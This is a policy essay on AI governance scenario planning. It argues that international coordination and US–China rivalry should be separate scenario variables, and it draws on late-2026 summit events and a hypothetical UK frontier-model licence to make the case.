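In November, before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Bessent wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, which is a useful aim even if neither government intends to slow down.

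The summit was friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including remote access. After the summit, Bessent justified keeping the American lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese customers could buy with a licence, though Bessent said they were ordering few. In the same month, the United States was allowing China to buy some chips, withholding better ones and making an agreement on military AI.

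A defender of a merged axis could, with some reason, dismiss the agreement as talk. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent referred in one sentence to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A system that picks targets for a small raid might fit the first description but not the second. If nobody settles such questions, late 2026 belongs in the crowded row with light regulation, weak coordination and intense rivalry.

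The incident channel will be easier to judge. If a serious AI accident occurs and the government responsible uses the channel to warn the other, the two countries will have coordinated meaningfully. If it does not give a warning, the sceptics will have a strong case. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could test the détente. A scenario set written now should include both outcomes, which is possible only if coordination can vary while rivalry stays high.

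### Late 2026 in each set's terms

A simple way to test a scenario set is to describe the present using only its variables and see what the description leaves out. The scores and positions below are rough readings of the axes.

| Set | Late 2026 in its variables | What the description loses |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Cooperation of about 2 | Whether the cause is hostile rivals or reluctant allies |
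| UK, 2026 | Cooperation of about 3 | The simultaneous agreement and chip controls |
| *AI 2027* | Before the fork, with rivalry and no treaty | The incident channel and military understanding |
| *AI 2040* | Before the 2029 choice, closest to Plans C and D | Agreements that fall short of a verified slowdown |
| OECD, 2024 | Partial safety and partial inclusion | Which governments acted, and how |
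| OECD, 2026 | Already beyond Progress Stalls | Every law, agreement and export control |
| World Economic Forum, June 2025 | Volatile, with regulation easing and tightening | US–China contacts and the content of each rule |
| World Economic Forum, December 2025 | Between stable and volatile, with fast adoption | The European law, and the difference between a truce and moderate relations |
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | Fast AI progress, with workforce readiness hard to judge | Nearly all international events |
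| PwC | Closest to Tense Transition | That regulation and cooperation moved separately |
| EY | Growth, perhaps approaching Transform | Both international factors |
| RAND, 2023 | Mostly private American control | European law and US–China contacts |
| RAND, 2025 | Several developers, with the winner unknown | Any governance that has not yet changed the balance of power |
| Sullivan and Feldman | China's aims disputed, catching up made harder by chip controls | The agreement and foreign regulation |
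| CFG | Fast progress by a few leading companies | Whether politics resembles Diplomacy or Arms Race |
| CIGI | Short of superintelligence, with several developers | Relations between governments |
| Barnett and Scher | Light-Touch, with some extra security | European rules and limited agreements between rivals |
| Kilian and colleagues | Intense racing with weak to moderate international governance | Domestic law |

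The 2026 UK revision shows the loss most clearly because its stories include so many features of late 2026. The understanding on military AI resembles the shared red lines in Augmented Growth, which scores 5 for cooperation. Slow Burn, which scores 3, includes government trade controls, and Open Frontier, which scores 2, includes rival spheres of influence and export controls. Late 2026 has elements of all three stories, and an official might reasonably score it 3, but the only published story with that score contains no agreements.

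The Government Office for Science writes that humans stay "in the loop" for most military uses in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but it mentions no agreement requiring this in either scenario. In Augmented Growth, international red lines require it. An army that keeps people in charge because its software is unreliable may stop doing so when the software improves, but an agreement would give it at least one reason not to.

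The Office expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios, so the mixture seen in late 2026 is not a reason to reject the set. But an official who wants to combine the military agreement from one scenario with the chip controls from another needs a separate setting for each, and the published score gives only the average.

The technology-led sets have a different weakness. Events have ruled out some of their scenarios, which is useful, but this doesn't show governments which political future they are entering. Events have contradicted CFG's Plateau, in which models in 2026 still "fumble basic reasoning tasks" and American investment stalls. They have also contradicted the OECD's lowest trajectory, which allows for AI completing four-hour software tasks with 50% reliability by mid-2030. Figures from the evaluator METR, cited by the Government Office for Science, had already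 reached 12 hours in February 2026. But CFG's Diplomacy and Arms Race both start from the same growth in computing power, and late 2026 has some of the politics of each.

Kilian's table handles US–China relations best, because it can record a race and shared norms at the same time. Sullivan and Feldman's framework is better for the chip rule, because it has an axis for how easily rivals can catch up. Neither covers the EU's amendment. An official would have to combine parts of at least three sets to record all the events above.

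### Factors that influence one another

The best argument for a merged axis is that its parts often change together. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so rivalry was affecting domestic policy. The substitution effects that an expert described to the OECD are another link, since a strict national law works better if developers cannot escape it by moving abroad. According to the first UK set, conflict can also make agreements harder to reach.

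This evidence shows that the factors are correlated, but not that they are the same. If they were, they would always change together. In November 2026, Washington tightened its chip controls and reached an understanding with Beijing in the same week. The agreement was small, but it shows that tighter rivalry and new coordination can coexist.

A strong correlation can still leave out many possible futures. Suppose, for illustration, that rivalry is intense in 70 of 100 futures, and that coordination is weak in 56 of those 70 and in 9 of the 30 calm ones. Then 23 of the 100 futures don't fit the pattern in which intense rivalry goes with weak coordination.

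| | Weak coordination | Strong coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 56 | 14 |
| Low rivalry | 9 | 21 |

The correlation is substantial, at about 0.48, but a cooperation–conflict axis would still omit 23 of the 100 futures, namely the 14 in which rivals have an agreement and the nine in which friendly countries have none. If the two percentages were 90% and 10%, the correlation would rise to about 0.77 and the axis would still omit ten futures. Authors might reasonably decide that ten in a hundred is too few for a story, but they should say so, so that readers who disagree about the percentages can object.

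A merged axis also prevents authors from stating the influence they use to justify merging. The claim that rivalry makes agreement harder needs separate variables for rivalry and agreement. Separating them also lets an author ask when the effect fails or reverses, as it does when a dangerous incident frightens rivals into talking.

It is unclear whether rivalry makes regulation stricter or lighter. It can lead a government to free its companies from rules, as Trump's remark suggests, or to take control of them, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Of the 33 published stories with intense rivalry in the eight-future table, 16 have strict regulation and 17 have light regulation. An author who merges regulation with rivalry has to choose one effect and leave out the other without saying so.

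### Few stories, and combinations that make no sense

Readers can work with only a few stories. A department with one afternoon for a workshop will not get through eight worlds, let alone CFG's ten endings. But authors can add variables without adding stories. The British revision did this when it gave labour displacement its own score, and it could have done the same for rivalry.

Writing fewer stories does leave out some futures. When the variables are separate, a department can at least see which futures are missing and write those stories itself. With a merged axis, it would first have to notice that the axis combines two questions.

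The other practical objection is that some combinations of variables make no sense. Experts had to reject more than half of the combinations in the 2023 UK set, and every new variable creates more to check. Merging two variables beforehand avoids much of this work.

It also removes combinations before anyone has examined them. CFG did examine its pairs, but it still ruled out a kind of arms race that it then wrote a story about. Such mistakes are easier to fix when authors list what they excluded and why.

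Whether a combination makes sense can also depend on details that a label leaves out. "Strong coordination" could mean an incident channel, which fits with light regulation, or a treaty that limits training, which hardly does. An expert asked only whether "light regulation" fits "strong coordination" might say no and so rule out the incident channel along with the treaty, although Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up such a channel.

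Merging does little harm when the reader would respond in the same way to all the merged parts. A manufacturer choosing how many spare parts to keep may not care whether a war, a tariff or a failed trade agreement delays its shipments, so a single "disruption" axis would serve it well. Merging does more harm to a government writing AI law, which would use different clauses to respond to a hostile power and to a missing agreement.

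### Testing a licence for frontier developers

Suppose British officials propose a licence for any company that trains or sells the most capable AI models in the United Kingdom. Developers would have to pass outside safety tests and report serious incidents. The officials want to know how many of the frontier models used in Britain would have passed the tests by 2030.

The Government Office for Science advises officials to ask which features of each scenario would help or hinder a policy, and how they might adapt the policy. Treating coordination and rivalry as separate variables gives officials four sets of conditions to test a policy against. The percentages are invented and show the share of models that pass the tests under two assumptions about what matters most.

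| Coordination | Rivalry | What happens to the licence | Share tested if agreement matters more | Share tested if rivalry matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Countries accept one another's test results, so developers gain little by leaving | 90% | 90% |
| Strong | High | Common test methods exist, but governments keep some results secret and want exemptions for defence work | 80% | 50% |
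| Weak | Low | Few people demand security exemptions, but developers face duplicate tests or move to lenient countries | 50% | 80% |
| Weak | High | Developers threaten to leave, and ministers grant exemptions to avoid falling behind | 40% | 40% |

A cooperation–conflict axis includes only the top and bottom rows. Under either assumption, officials would see the licence succeed at 90% in a cooperative world and struggle at 40% in a hostile one, and would probably conclude that Britain should wait for better international relations.

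In the middle rows, the advice depends on why the licence struggles. If agreement matters more, common tests would raise the share from 40% to 80% even with rivalry unchanged. Britain should then introduce the licence and concentrate on getting other countries to recognise the results. If rivalry matters more, the same agreement would raise the share only to 50%. Britain would then do better to create a narrow exemption for defence work, with cleared staff testing the exempt models in secret so that they still receive some scrutiny.

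If relations are calm but countries have no agreement, security exemptions are no longer the main worry. A developer may still have to repeat similar tests in London, Brussels and Washington, so officials could let the regulator accept foreign tests that meet British standards, or charge lower fees to companies that have already passed such tests. Officials would have little reason to consider either option if they planned with a scenario in which weak coordination always comes with hostility.

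Foreign regulation should then vary too. If the United States licensed its own developers, Britain could rely on much of the American evidence. If it did not, a British licence might be the first binding test those developers faced, and they could refuse to sell in Britain. That threat would be serious in a world like Transformation Economy, where two American companies supply nearly everyone. The same British licence could therefore work much better under strong American rules than under weak ones, even if coordination and rivalry were unchanged.

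Britain also partly controls coordination, as its refusal to sign in Paris showed. The Office tells officials to ask whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely. A licence might do so if other countries copied it or if its tests became the basis for a common standard. Officials could run the exercise twice, first treating coordination as outside Britain's control and then assuming that Britain actively tries to change it.

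The row with strong coordination and high rivalry is especially relevant to a law drafted in late 2026, because the US and China have begun to discuss how to test models while each tries to stay ahead of the other. If those talks produce shared methods, a British regulator will have to decide whether to trust results from a Chinese laboratory, which findings it can send back, and who may see the rest. These questions would not come up in a scenario set that merges coordination and rivalry into one axis, because none of its scenarios would include rivals who share tests.
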